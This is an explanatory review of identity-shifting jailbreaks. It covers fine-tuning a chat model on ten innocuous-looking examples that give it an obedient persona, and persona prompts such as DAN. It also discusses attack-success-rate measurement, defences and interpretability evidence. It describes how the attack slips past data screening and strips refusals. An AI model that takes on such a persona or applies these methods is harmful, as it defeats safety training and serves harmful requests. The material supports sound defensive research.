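# Identity-Shifting Jailbreak Attacks on Safety-Tuned Language Models: Success Rates, Run-to-Run Variation and Fair Comparison of Defences

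## What an identity-shifting attack is and how its success is counted

An identity-shifting attack removes the safety behaviour of a chat model, an AI system that answers written requests in conversation. The attacker gives the model a new identity whose first rule is to obey, and the model then answers requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers measure the damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model complies with. They also use the ASR to judge defences. A good defence should leave it low after the attack.

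The measured success rate can vary widely between runs of the same attack. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) protected one model with the defence of that name, attacked it three times in the same way and measured success rates of 12%, 38% and 77%. A paper with a single run could have reported any of these, making the defence look strong, middling or close to useless. Perin and colleagues reported the average, 42.3%, and listed the separate runs in an appendix.

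### Safety tuning, system prompts and fine-tuning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by computing how probable each possible next token is. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, several billion numbers set during training. A long first phase of training on ordinary text produces a model that will continue almost anything, harmful or not. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. In instruction tuning, the model learns from written examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's ratings of answers to adjust the weights. Perin and colleagues used a related method, direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Safety tuning is the part of this further training that deals with harmful requests.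 A safety-tuned model normally refuses a request for help with identity theft, either by saying it cannot help or by turning the conversation to something acceptable.

A conversation with a language model is divided into labelled parts. The first is usually a system prompt, in which a developer sets the model's role, tone and limits. The user's message comes next, followed by the model's answer. A system prompt affects the model only while it is part of the conversation, because it does not change the model's weights.

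Fine-tuning does change the weights. It is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples, and most customers have ordinary reasons for it: OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide mentions classification, translation and answers in a fixed format. Each example holds a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and the desired answer *a*. The training procedure looks for weights *θ* that make the desired answers as probable as possible, which means making this sum small:

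−log p(a₁ | s₁, u₁; θ) − log p(a₂ | s₂, u₂; θ) − … − log p(aₘ | sₘ, uₘ; θ)

Here *m* is the number of examples. Each term is close to zero when the model gives the desired answer a high probability, and large when the probability is low. The procedure adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch. No term in the sum concerns refusals, so if the adjustments happen to weaken them, the procedure does not correct this.

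### Two forms of the attack

The simpler form is the prompt-only identity shift, in which the attacker writes into the conversation, often in the system prompt, that the model is now somebody else and must do as it is told. This is a type of role-play jailbreak. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a safety-tuned model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

In October 2023, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) introduced the form of the attack that retrains the model, and "identity-shifting attack" refers to that form from here on. Qi and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on a chat version of Llama-2, whose weights Meta had published. Before fine-tuning, the system prompt announcing the new identity did not break either model and often triggered refusals, which led Qi and colleagues to suspect that OpenAI had trained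 specifically against this kind of role-play. After fine-tuning, most of the refusals disappeared under the same system prompt, so the difference must come from the training.

Qi and colleagues wrote the training set of ten examples by hand, each with the system prompt that announces the new identity. In half, the user asks the model about itself and the answer restates that the model is obedient. In the other half, the user makes an everyday request, such as for an explanation or a recipe, and the answer opens with a fixed phrase of agreement and then fulfils the request. None of the ten examples is openly harmful.

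The identity-shifting attack was designed to get past screening of training data. The same paper describes a cruder attack, which fine-tunes the model on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and a vendor could hope to stop that one by screening customers' data. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, check examples from both attacks. It flagged all 100 of the openly harmful examples and none of the ten identity examples. OpenAI's moderation tool also flagged none of the ten.

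Later papers have changed both the attack and its name. Perin and colleagues kept the ten examples, but *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models, uses 100 in its "Identity Role Shift Attack". These are rewritten items from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Because the amount of training data differs tenfold, a success rate for one version is weak evidence about the other.

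The abbreviation ISA is also used for two different attacks. In *No Two Devils Alike* (2024), a study of how fine-tuning attacks work inside a model, it stands for "identity-shifting attack". In *Friend or Foe* (2025), it stands for "intent shift attack", an unrelated method that rewords a harmful request to look like innocent curiosity and does not give the model a new identity. *Friend or Foe* also reports an experiment in fine-tuning on harmless data rewritten in the style of its attack, so "fine-tuned with ISA" could refer to either attack.

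### Who can mount it

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants and can do. Qi and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a model without safety limits and has one privilege, the ability to fine-tune the model. An attacker can have that privilege in two ways.

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own or rented machines, and if the weights are published, anyone can download them. Without the weights, an attacker can use a vendor's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads examples, the vendor trains a private copy of the model, and the customer can use that copy without seeing its weights. Qi and colleagues assumed that the attacker accepts the vendor's standard training procedure and controls little except the data. When they ran their tests, the number of epochs was the only training setting OpenAI let customers change. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on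 ten openly harmful examples cost them less than $0.20.

Perin and colleagues allow for a stronger attacker, who holds the weights and can train them in any way. This matters for comparing defences because some work only against the weaker attacker. For instance, a vendor can mix examples of refusal into every customer's training data, but an attacker who runs the training alone will leave them out. LoX modifies the weights before release by exaggerating the change that safety tuning made to them, so it is in place whether the attacker trains through the vendor or alone.

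The account route has also changed since 2023. OpenAI's guide sets a minimum of ten examples for a fine-tuning job, which the original attack would just meet. Once a job is finished, OpenAI now tests the new model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from deployment if too many answers in any category fail. Someone training downloaded weights faces no such check. OpenAI is also closing the service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers can start new jobs only until January 6, 2027. The page gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes that half of the original experiment impossible to repeat.

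Other fine-tuning services are still available. Google Cloud offers fine-tuning of Google's Gemini models, and Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a rented service that lets customers train models on their own data with a few lines of code. Somebody could attempt the attack through either service, but it would not necessarily succeed.

### From answers to a success rate

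To measure the attack, researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to the fine-tuned model and collect its answers. A judge then decides which answers count as successes for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes an answer R and the request P behind it, and returns 1 for a success and 0 for anything else. The attack success rate over *n* requests is then

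ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

or, in words, successes divided by test requests. If a model receives 100 requests and the judge counts 38 of its answers as successes, the ASR is 38/100, or 38%. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote about attacks through prompts and expressly left fine-tuning attacks aside, since those need a different set-up. The arithmetic is the same for both, provided that the model answering the requests is the one that came out of the fine-tuning.

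The more requests a test list contains, the less each answer affects the success rate. Perin and colleagues used the first 100 requests of AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful instructions, so each answer counted for one percentage point. Qi and colleagues wrote a list of 330 requests, thirty in each of eleven categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, so each answer counted for 0.3 points. They at first withheld the list for safety reasons, but with the peer-reviewed version of the paper (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) they began to share it, under the name HEx-PHI, with researchers who sign an agreement.

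Most judges in this literature give more than a yes or no. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 read the vendor's usage policy, the request, the answer and a set of scoring rules, and rate the answer from 1 to 5. The table shows a paraphrase of the scale and an invented example result for ten requests.

| Score | What the answer does | Answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, or steers towards something the policy allows | 4 |
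| 2 | Gives a warning, or general information with nothing objectionable in it | 1 |
| 3 | Takes up the request without due caution, but does not fully serve its purpose | 1 |
| 4 | Contains prohibited content, but does not directly fulfil the request | 1 |
| 5 | Breaks the policy and does exactly what the user asked | 3 |

Qi and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer scores 5. Perin and colleagues do the same, but with revised scoring rules and a different judge model, GPT-4o mini. Under this rule, the invented model has an ASR of 30%. Counting 4s as well would raise the ASR for the same ten answers to 40%, and counting 3s too would raise it to 50%. Qi and colleagues also report average scores, and the invented model's average is 2.8.

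The cut-off is strict because an answer can avoid refusing and still give the attacker nothing useful. When Qi and colleagues asked one of their fine-tuned models for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, the article it produced concluded that large studies had found no link. A program that searches for stock refusal phrases counted this as a success, but GPT-4 scored it 1, and the human readers agreed with GPT-4. Perin and colleagues also found that pushing their defence too far left a model producing meaningless text, which is neither a refusal nor useful to an attacker. Counting only 5s excludes both kinds of answer from the success rate, provided the judge applies its rules correctly. However, this means a low ASR can come from a model that can no longer answer anything properly, and the ASR alone does not show whether this has happened.

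Because only a score of 5 counts as a success, an answer with plainly prohibited content counts as a failed attack if it scores a 4. No cut-off is obviously right, and Qi and colleagues themselves drew the line between harmful and harmless at 3 when they checked GPT-4's scores against human ones. Papers can also use the same label for different counts. Qi and colleagues call the share of 5s the "harmfulness rate" and use "attack success rate" for a different set of results, on AdvBench, which they scored by searching for refusal phrases. Perin and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of 5s.

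### Runs and seeds

A run is one complete repetition of the attack. In each run, researchers start from the same safety-tuned model, fine-tune it on the attack examples, give it every test request and score its answers to get one ASR. Giving the 100 requests to an already fine-tuned model again does not count as a second run, because the fine-tuning has not been repeated.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A computer derives these choices from a starting number called the seed, so runs with the same seed have the same choices, and changing the seed changes them.

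The 12%, 38% and 77% are therefore three measurements of how well the defence holds up, even though they are based on 300 answers. The 100 answers within a run all come from a single set of weights, so if the fine-tuning happens to do unusual damage in that run, it affects all of them. More test requests would measure the attack's success rate on that one model more precisely, but would not show how the next run might turn out.

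## How often the attack succeeds, and on which models

Headline success rates for the identity-shifting attack on undefended models range from 7% to 90%. Nearly all come from a single run per model, so each is as uncertain as any one of the three LoX results would have been alone.

### The first results, from 2023

Qi and colleagues first tested the identity prompt without fine-tuning. They gave their 330 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a version of Llama-2 with seven billion weights. GPT-4, as judge, gave none of the answers a score of 5, so the prompt alone had a success rate of 0% on both models.

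They then fine-tuned each model on the ten identity examples and repeated the test requests. After 3, 5 and 10 epochs, the success rates were 7.3%, 49.1% and 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. The test requests addressed the model by its new name, as the training examples did, so the rates might be lower for a user who does not keep up the new identity.

The amount of training mattered far more for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for Llama-2. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack hardly worked after three epochs but nearly always worked after ten. On Llama-2, the success rate fell slightly between five and ten epochs, by 13 requests out of 330, but one result for each setting is not enough to tell whether that fall is real. Qi and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned models on ordinary data, where longer training did not always do more damage. They suspected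 overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse at answering anything else, including harmful requests.

These rates count only answers that scored 5, and the average scores limit how much counting 4s as well could raise the rates. After five epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.08 on the five-point scale. Since 49.1% of its answers scored 5, the others must have averaged about 1.2, so most of them were plain refusals. Counting 4s could have added at most about four percentage points. Llama-2 averaged 4.27 after five epochs, and its answers below 5 averaged about 2.4, so counting 4s could have added up to 13 points.

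The cruder attack, which uses ten openly harmful examples, raised the success rate from 1.8% to 88.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% on Llama-2 after five epochs. At the same number of epochs, the identity-shifting attack was about 40 points behind on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22 points ahead on Llama-2. It caught up on GPT-3.5 Turbo only at ten epochs. On this evidence, neither attack is stronger in general, but the comparison is loose because the two attacks used different system prompts.

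### A retest on ten models

Two years later, Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, ran the identity-shifting attack on ten models as a baseline for other work. They shuffled the original ten examples, which can weaken the attack considerably. They tested the models on AdvBench and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7b | 50.38% |
| Llama-2-7b | 50.00% |
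| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.85% |
| Qwen3-8b | 48.08% |
| Llama-3-8b | 40.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama3-8b | 20.19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.15% |
| GPT-4o | 11.15% |

Alibaba developed the Qwen models. The DeepSeek model is a Llama-3 model that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained further on the output of its own reasoning model.

Xie and colleagues concluded that the attack generally works less well on more capable models. The OpenAI results fit that conclusion, with a success rate of almost 49% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 11% and 19% on its four successors. The other results fit it less well. Qwen3-8b is a generation newer than Qwen2.5-7b but resisted the attack hardly any better, and the attack succeeded half as often on the DeepSeek model as on the Llama-3 model, which has the same design. Xie and colleagues also trained the five open models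 on their own machines and the five OpenAI models through OpenAI's service, so a difference between the two groups could come from the training procedure as much as from the models.

Their judge was stricter than the one Qi and colleagues used in that it gave a 3, not a 5, to answers that agreed to a harmful request but supplied nothing useful. This matters most for GPT-4o, which has the lowest success rate in the column but the second-highest average score, 3.15. If only scores above 3 counted as successes, nearly all of GPT-4o's other answers must have scored exactly 3. GPT-4o would then have agreed to almost every request but rarely supplied anything useful, and counting scores of 3 as successes would have raised its success rate to above 90%.

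That inference depends on the reported numbers, and some of them must be wrong. The table in *Attack via Overfitting* correctly gives the column's average as 32.23%, but the text gives 28.94%. The Llama-2 row reports a 50% success rate and an average score of 2.02, but if half the answers scored 4 or more and the rest scored at least 1, the average would be at least 2.5. No single cut-off fits both the Llama-2 and GPT-4o rows, because counting 3s as successes would make the Llama-2 figures possible but would limit GPT-4o's average to 2.34, which is below the reported value.

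The check on the judge has a similar problem. Xie and colleagues compared the judge with human scores on 100 answers and report 92% accuracy, a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 14%. On the usual definitions, those two error rates imply an accuracy between 86% and 88%, not the reported 92%. The large gap between the top and bottom of the column may well be real despite these problems, but differences of a few points between neighbouring rows are too small to rely on.

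### Results from 2026

*Safety at One Shot* reports the highest recent rates. The attack raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.5% to 84.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 12.1% to 90.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.6% to 81.8% on Mistral-7B. The final rates on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are similar, but the attack added 83 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 58 on Mistral-7B, because more of the requests already worked on Mistral-7B before the attack.

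Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, got much lower success rates from a rebuilt version of the attack. They added the identity prompt and a fixed obedient opening to ten everyday requests, and left out the examples in which the model describes itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 23.67% when they adjusted all of the model's weights and 64.00% when they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The data and the model were the same, so the 40-point difference comes from the training method, unless chance produced part of it. They give each figure a margin of about one point, which seems to come from sampling five answers to every request. If so, it shows how much one fine-tuned model's answers vary, not how much results vary between fine-tuning runs.

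Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the attack damages a model's other abilities. GPT-4o lost less than two percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems, but GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the four OpenAI models they attacked, fell from 82.49% to 1.67% after the fine-tuning. Two other attacks left it with similarly low scores, so the drop was probably caused by the training settings rather than the new identity. An attack success rate would be hard to interpret for a model this impaired, because an attacker gains little from a model that complies but can no longer do the task.

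Screening has improved since 2023, when neither GPT-4 nor OpenAI's moderation tool flagged any of the ten identity examples. Yoon and colleagues gave their version to five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all five flagged every example on every check. The instructions told these models to look for data designed to weaken safety training, which made the task easier. OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged none of the examples, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted them. A vendor that screened data with one of the newer models and the same instructions could stop this version of the attack before training.

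No published study has tested the fine-tuned attack on a model released in 2026. The newest models in these studies, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8b, date from the spring of 2025. For OpenAI's models, the gap is partly due to limited access. In April 2026, OpenAI listed only the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families for the kind of fine-tuning Yoon and colleagues were studying. Researchers face no comparable restriction in testing newer models with downloadable weights.

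### Persona prompts without fine-tuning

The prompt-only identity shift belongs to a larger family of persona prompts with a longer record. The best known is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, report that it succeeded at least 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when it was released. The figure comes from an earlier study and may describe only the most effective versions of the prompt. At least one prompt of this general kind no longer worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo by October 2023, when Qi and colleagues measured a success rate of 0%.

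Luo and Han (2026) report the fullest recent measurements in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tested DAN and two other well-known persona prompts on six models, with 100 harmful requests and five tries per request, and counted a request as a success if any try worked. They also sent each request five times without a persona, which shows how much the persona contributes.

On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, the three prompts succeeded on 95% to 100% of requests, compared with 58% when the requests were sent alone. On Llama-3, the prompts raised the success rate from 16% to between 33% and 59%. They rarely worked on Llama-2, where they succeeded on 5% to 9% of requests, compared with 4% without them. On GPT-3.5, success depended almost entirely on the prompt. The three prompts succeeded on 64%, 33% and 2% of requests, compared with 46% without them.

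On GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the persona prompts succeeded on 0% or 1% of requests, while requests without a persona succeeded on 7% and 5%, respectively. Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models to recognise these fixed characters. If so, using one now makes the model more likely to refuse. Qi and colleagues already suspected in 2023 that OpenAI had trained its models this way.

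*The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026) reports mostly similar results from a smaller test, which used DAN as a baseline on twelve AdvBench tasks. DAN failed on all twelve with OpenAI's GPT models and succeeded on three (25%) with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its success rate across all the models was 9.5%.

These low rates come from old, public prompts that developers have had years to train against, so they are weak evidence of how well new prompts work. *Persona Attack* (2026) reports that a newly written persona succeeded on GPT-4o 75% of the time in a single message and 95% of the time when the attacker built it up in steps. Luo and Han had found that none of the three older prompts worked on GPT-4o, though they may have tested a different version. Testing a defence against DAN alone would therefore reveal very little about how it handles personas in general.

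There are demonstrations of persona prompts working on models released in 2026, but no measured success rates. Ackles and Whitson analyse one such prompt, which a hobbyist wrote for Anthropic's Claude models. The hobbyist has posted examples of Claude Opus 4.6 producing prohibited material, but examples chosen by an attacker do not show how often the prompt fails. For the later Opus 5.5, the hobbyist has switched to a method that does not rely on a persona. Luo and Han say they left the most advanced commercial models out of their study because its attacks had success rates near zero on those models in pilot runs.

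The closest measurement for such models is of persuasion, where the attacker argues for an answer without giving the model a new identity. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a single persuasive message worked in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judges found the answer harmful. All three rates are low, but the later version of Fable had the highest, so resistance does not always improve between releases.

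### Why the headline rates cannot be ranked

The gap between studies of a single model is as wide as most of the gaps between models, so these figures don't show that Qwen2.5-7B is the weakest model or that the attack has grown stronger since 2023. On Qwen2.5-7B, Xie and colleagues measured a success rate of 50.38%, while *Safety at One Shot* reports 90.3%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published rates are 23.67%, 64.00% and 84.5%.

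Some of the disagreement between studies exists before the attack. The unattacked Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.5% of harmful requests in *Safety at One Shot* and 11.33% in the tests of Yoon and colleagues. Both used Qi and colleagues' HEx-PHI list, although Yoon and colleagues used a version with 300 requests instead of 330. Yoon and colleagues judged only whether an answer was an attempt to serve the harmful purpose, while *Safety at One Shot* used the HarmBench classifier, a language model built for judging such answers. After the attack, the rate was higher in *Safety at One Shot*. A more lenient judge would not produce that reversal, so the training examples and the training method are the more likely cause.

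The studies also differ in temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Qi and colleagues tested at 0, and Yoon and colleagues tested at 1. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of chance in prompt-based jailbreaks, found that moving from 0 to 1 changed success rates by up to 18 points, raising some attacks' rates and lowering others'. The ranking of the attacks within the study stayed the same. This gives some support for comparing attacks within one experiment, but not for comparing a rate measured at 0 with one measured at 1.

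The number of tries can matter even more. In several parts of their study, Luo and Han sent the same requests to the same Vicuna model without any jailbreak, allowing a different number of tries each time. At least one try succeeded for 58% of the requests with 5 tries, 83% with 15, 94% with 36 and 98% with 80.

The table sets out these differences for the main studies. All of them used fine-tuning except Luo and Han.

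| Study | Model | Test set | Judge and rule for a success | Number of runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-7b-Chat | Their own 330 requests | GPT-4, score of 5 | One result per setting | 7.3% to 87.3%, depending on model and epochs |
| Perin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B with their own safety tuning | First 100 requests of AdvBench | GPT-4o mini, score of 5 | Three | 84.3% on average, undefended |
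| Xie and colleagues | Ten models | AdvBench, 520 requests | GPT-4.1-mini, apparently a score above 3 | One result per model | 11.15% to 50.38% |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | HEx-PHI, 330 requests | HarmBench classifier, harmful or not | One result per model | 81.8% to 90.3% |
| Yoon and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | HEx-PHI, 300 requests | GPT-5-mini, yes or no | One result per training method, averaging five answers per request | 23.67% and 64.00% |
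| Luo and Han | Six models | JBB-Behaviors, 100 requests | HarmBench classifier, any success in five tries | No fine-tuning to repeat | 0% to 100%, depending on model and prompt |

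## How a new identity weakens a model's refusals

A fine-tuned model may comply with a harmful request because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them as well as before and comply anyway. Success rates can't show which explanation is right, because they measure only how often the model complies. For identity shifting, evidence from inside the model favours the second explanation.

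Most of that evidence comes from *No Two Devils Alike*, in which Leong, Cheng and colleagues compared the attack with a cruder one that uses openly harmful examples. They tried both on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with ten examples each, and chose versions of the two fine-tuned models whose answers were about equally harmful. Differences inside the models should therefore reflect how the attacks work rather than how well they succeed. They divide a refusal into three stages: recognising that a request is harmful, starting to refuse, and completing the refusal. They studied only this model, so the details may differ in others.

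### Recognising a harmful request

Llama-2-7B-Chat processes text in 32 layers. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates. The activations at the last token of the input determine the first word of the answer.

Leong and colleagues traced where refusals come from by writing 55 harmful requests and pairing each with a harmless version that differed in as few words as possible. They copied activations from the harmful version into the harmless one, one layer and one token at a time, and measured how much each change shifted the model towards refusing. Information about the harmful words reached the last token at around layer 14, and later layers turned it into a refusal.

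They then built a probe, a simple test that reads one property from the activations, for each layer of the original model:

d = average activations for harmful requests − average activations for harmless requests

The further a request's activations lie along the direction *d*, the higher the probe's harmfulness score. In the original model, the probes reliably separated harmful from harmless requests from about layer 14. The same probes, unchanged, did almost as well on the identity-shifted model. After openly harmful training, they still worked in the middle layers, but their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19.

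Later studies suggest that even openly harmful training leaves much of this ability in place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six mostly newer models on 100 harmful examples each. Probes from the original models still tended to score harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the old cut-off often failed because the scores had shifted overall. In the same study, three base models with no safety tuning separated the prompts almost as well as their safety-tuned versions. The ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, but it is not a safeguard by itself because a model can have it and still never refuse.

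Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. According to an online summary of the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they added one direction or the other to the activations for a harmless request and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but adding the refusal direction mostly left it at no, even though the same addition makes a model refuse when it is given the request without that question.

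The two directions also come from different places in the input. Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness at the last token of the request, and refusal a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that begin the model's turn. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured both places in 138 versions of eight models, each fine-tuned on harmless data. At the end of the request, the original models' probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before fine-tuning in every version. At the last token before the answer, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that had become clearly more compliant, and to 87% in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

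Cao and colleagues did not test identity shifting, and they do not claim that the movement causes the lost refusals. Their result also doesn't fully fit the earlier one. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong and colleagues probed the last token before the answer, where Cao and colleagues found the change, but they found almost no change there after identity shifting. Identity shifting may differ from ordinary fine-tuning in this way. The older probes may also have missed a narrowing gap, because Leong and colleagues scored how well the probes sorted the requests, not how far apart the two groups were.

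### Starting and completing the refusal

Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. Lowering one token's logit by 1 while the others stay the same divides its odds by about 2.7. Leong and colleagues compared the logits of common first words before and after each attack. The words whose logits fell were mostly refusal openings such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". The average drop was 3.9 after identity shifting and 7.0 after openly harmful training. By themselves, these drops would divide the odds by about 50 and 1,100. The words whose logits rose, such as "Here" and "To", gained about 4 under both attacks.

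Identity shifting promoted agreement as strongly as the cruder attack did but suppressed refusal much less. "Of" and "Ful" gained the most after identity shifting, and both look like the beginnings of stock wording in the ten training examples.

Leong and colleagues also traced which parts of the model produced these changes. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both attacks promoted agreeing words through attention in the upper layers and, mainly, through the feed-forward part of the last layer. Openly harmful training, but not identity shifting, also weakened refusal words through the feed-forward parts of roughly layers 18 to 23, close to where the probes began to fail. In the identity-shifted model, the earlier layers kept much of their push towards refusal, but a push towards agreement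 near the end outweighed it.

The attack must weaken the model's tendency to carry a refusal through, as well as change how the answer opens, because supplying a refusal opening does not reliably make the answer safe. Leong and colleagues took refusals written by the original model, forced the fine-tuned models to begin with the first part of one, and let them continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the answers still turned unsafe about half as often as they did with no forced opening. The identity-shifted model generally did worse than the one trained on harmful examples. Adding Llama-2's standard safety instructions as a system prompt helped only a little.

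### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. (The lead author also led the original attack paper, but with a different team.) Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced the base version of Llama-2 to start with refusals of this kind, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A base model has already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Conversely, forcing the safety-tuned model to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful answers from near zero to 42.1%.

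There are several plausible reasons why safety training mainly affects the opening words of a reply. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that people put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too, and that common training methods discourage changing the model more than necessary. Qi, Panda and colleagues add that a model that always refuses at once almost never begins a harmful answer, so training has little chance to teach it to stop halfway. But the pattern is not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before answering, in which safety training affects the whole assessment rather than mainly the opening words.

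On this account, a habit of opening with agreement is dangerous even if the model learned it from requests for recipes. The agreement replaces the few opening tokens on which a refusal depends, and the rest of the answer tends to follow from that opening.

Qi, Panda and colleagues tested the account on identity shifting itself, with 100 examples in the original format. They changed the training procedure so that it resisted large changes to the first five tokens. In effect, they multiplied each token's contribution to the adjustment of the weights by

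w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β)

where *p_new* and *p_original* are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give to the training token. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the new probability rises above the old one. A larger *β* makes it shrink faster. They used 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after the fifth. If training has made a token ten times more probable, the multiplier is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. The first token had an intermediate value, 0.5.

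At the start of training, the two models are identical and the multiplier has no effect, so a few large early adjustments could break the refusals before the multiplier takes effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore added a warm-up, in which the adjustments start small and grow over the first ten steps. The warm-up greatly affected the success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | First five tokens restrained |
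|---|---|---|
| Without warm-up | 79.5% | 69.6% |
| With warm-up | 44.8% | 8.1% |

The restraint achieved little without the warm-up. With the warm-up and the weak setting (0.1) for all tokens, the success rate was 41.6%, so the fall to 8.1% came from protecting the opening in particular. The full method had a similar effect on a version of Google's Gemma, reducing the rate from 83.6% to 9.1%. The published figures for the warm-up comparison include no measure of spread.

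Another experiment in the same paper fits the account less well. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. Forcing the new model to start its answer with five harmful tokens then succeeded only 2.8% of the time, but ordinary identity-shifting fine-tuning still succeeded 53.9% of the time. If the attack had only supplied an agreeing opening, this model should usually have recovered. The fine-tuning presumably weakened the recovery as well, which agrees with what Leong and colleagues saw when they forced refusal openings. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that safety training should support recovery throughout an answer, not just a refusal at the start.

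### A new character or a habit of agreeing

The ten original examples teach the model both a new identity and a way to begin its answers, so the attack's success doesn't show which of the two matters. Qi and colleagues named the attack after the identity, but in one caption they attribute its success to the way answers begin, describing data that gets models to start every answer with agreement.

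The new character itself may weaken the refusals, in which case the model has stopped answering as an assistant that refuses some requests and now answers as an agent that obeys. Alternatively, the cause may be the form of the answer. The model would then have learned a fixed opening that displaces the refusal, and almost any name would work. The difference matters for defences, because a method that keeps the model close to its usual character could fail where one that protects the opening words succeeds.

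Research on personas gives some support to the character reading, since it shows that models represent character in a form that researchers can measure and change. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) identifies directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and uses them to monitor and control those traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same directions can flag individual training examples that are likely to shift a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. Nobody seems to have reported checking the identity-shifting examples this way.

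In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' activations that indicates how closely a model is keeping to its usual assistant character. They had three open models play 275 roles, then subtracted the average activations for those roles from the average for the models' normal behaviour. Prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of this direction made harmful answers much less common, and the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

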